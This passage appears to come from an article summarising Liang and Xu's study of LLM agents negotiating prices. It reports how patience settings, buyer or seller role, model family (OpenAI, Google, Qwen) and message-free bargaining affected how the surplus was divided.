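The models' behavior also depended heavily on their discount factors, which represent patience. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in surplus division that Liang and Xu could attribute to their experimental conditions. Agents still reached agreement in 98.9% of the main negotiations. A principal might therefore get better terms without insults or threats by describing its agent as more patient than the principal really is. The best patience setting varied by role and model. Because both agents knew both discount factors, the 90% figure doesn't distinguish the effect of patient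 agents holding out from that of impatient ones giving in.

Default firmness also depended on the role. When models bargained against themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Unlike the LAMEN averages, these figures separate the two roles and so reveal a bias, but they don't show whether Qwen models are tough buyers or soft sellers. Soft selling seems more likely, because Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other two companies' leading models. A tough seller persona would have much more room to raise that model's share than o3's.

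Liang and Xu also repeated the negotiations with numerical offers and no messages. Buyers running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini raised their share from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for Google's two stronger models shifted toward sellers. The messages therefore seem to affect the price even when nobody has told the agents what tone to take, and they favor different sides in different models.
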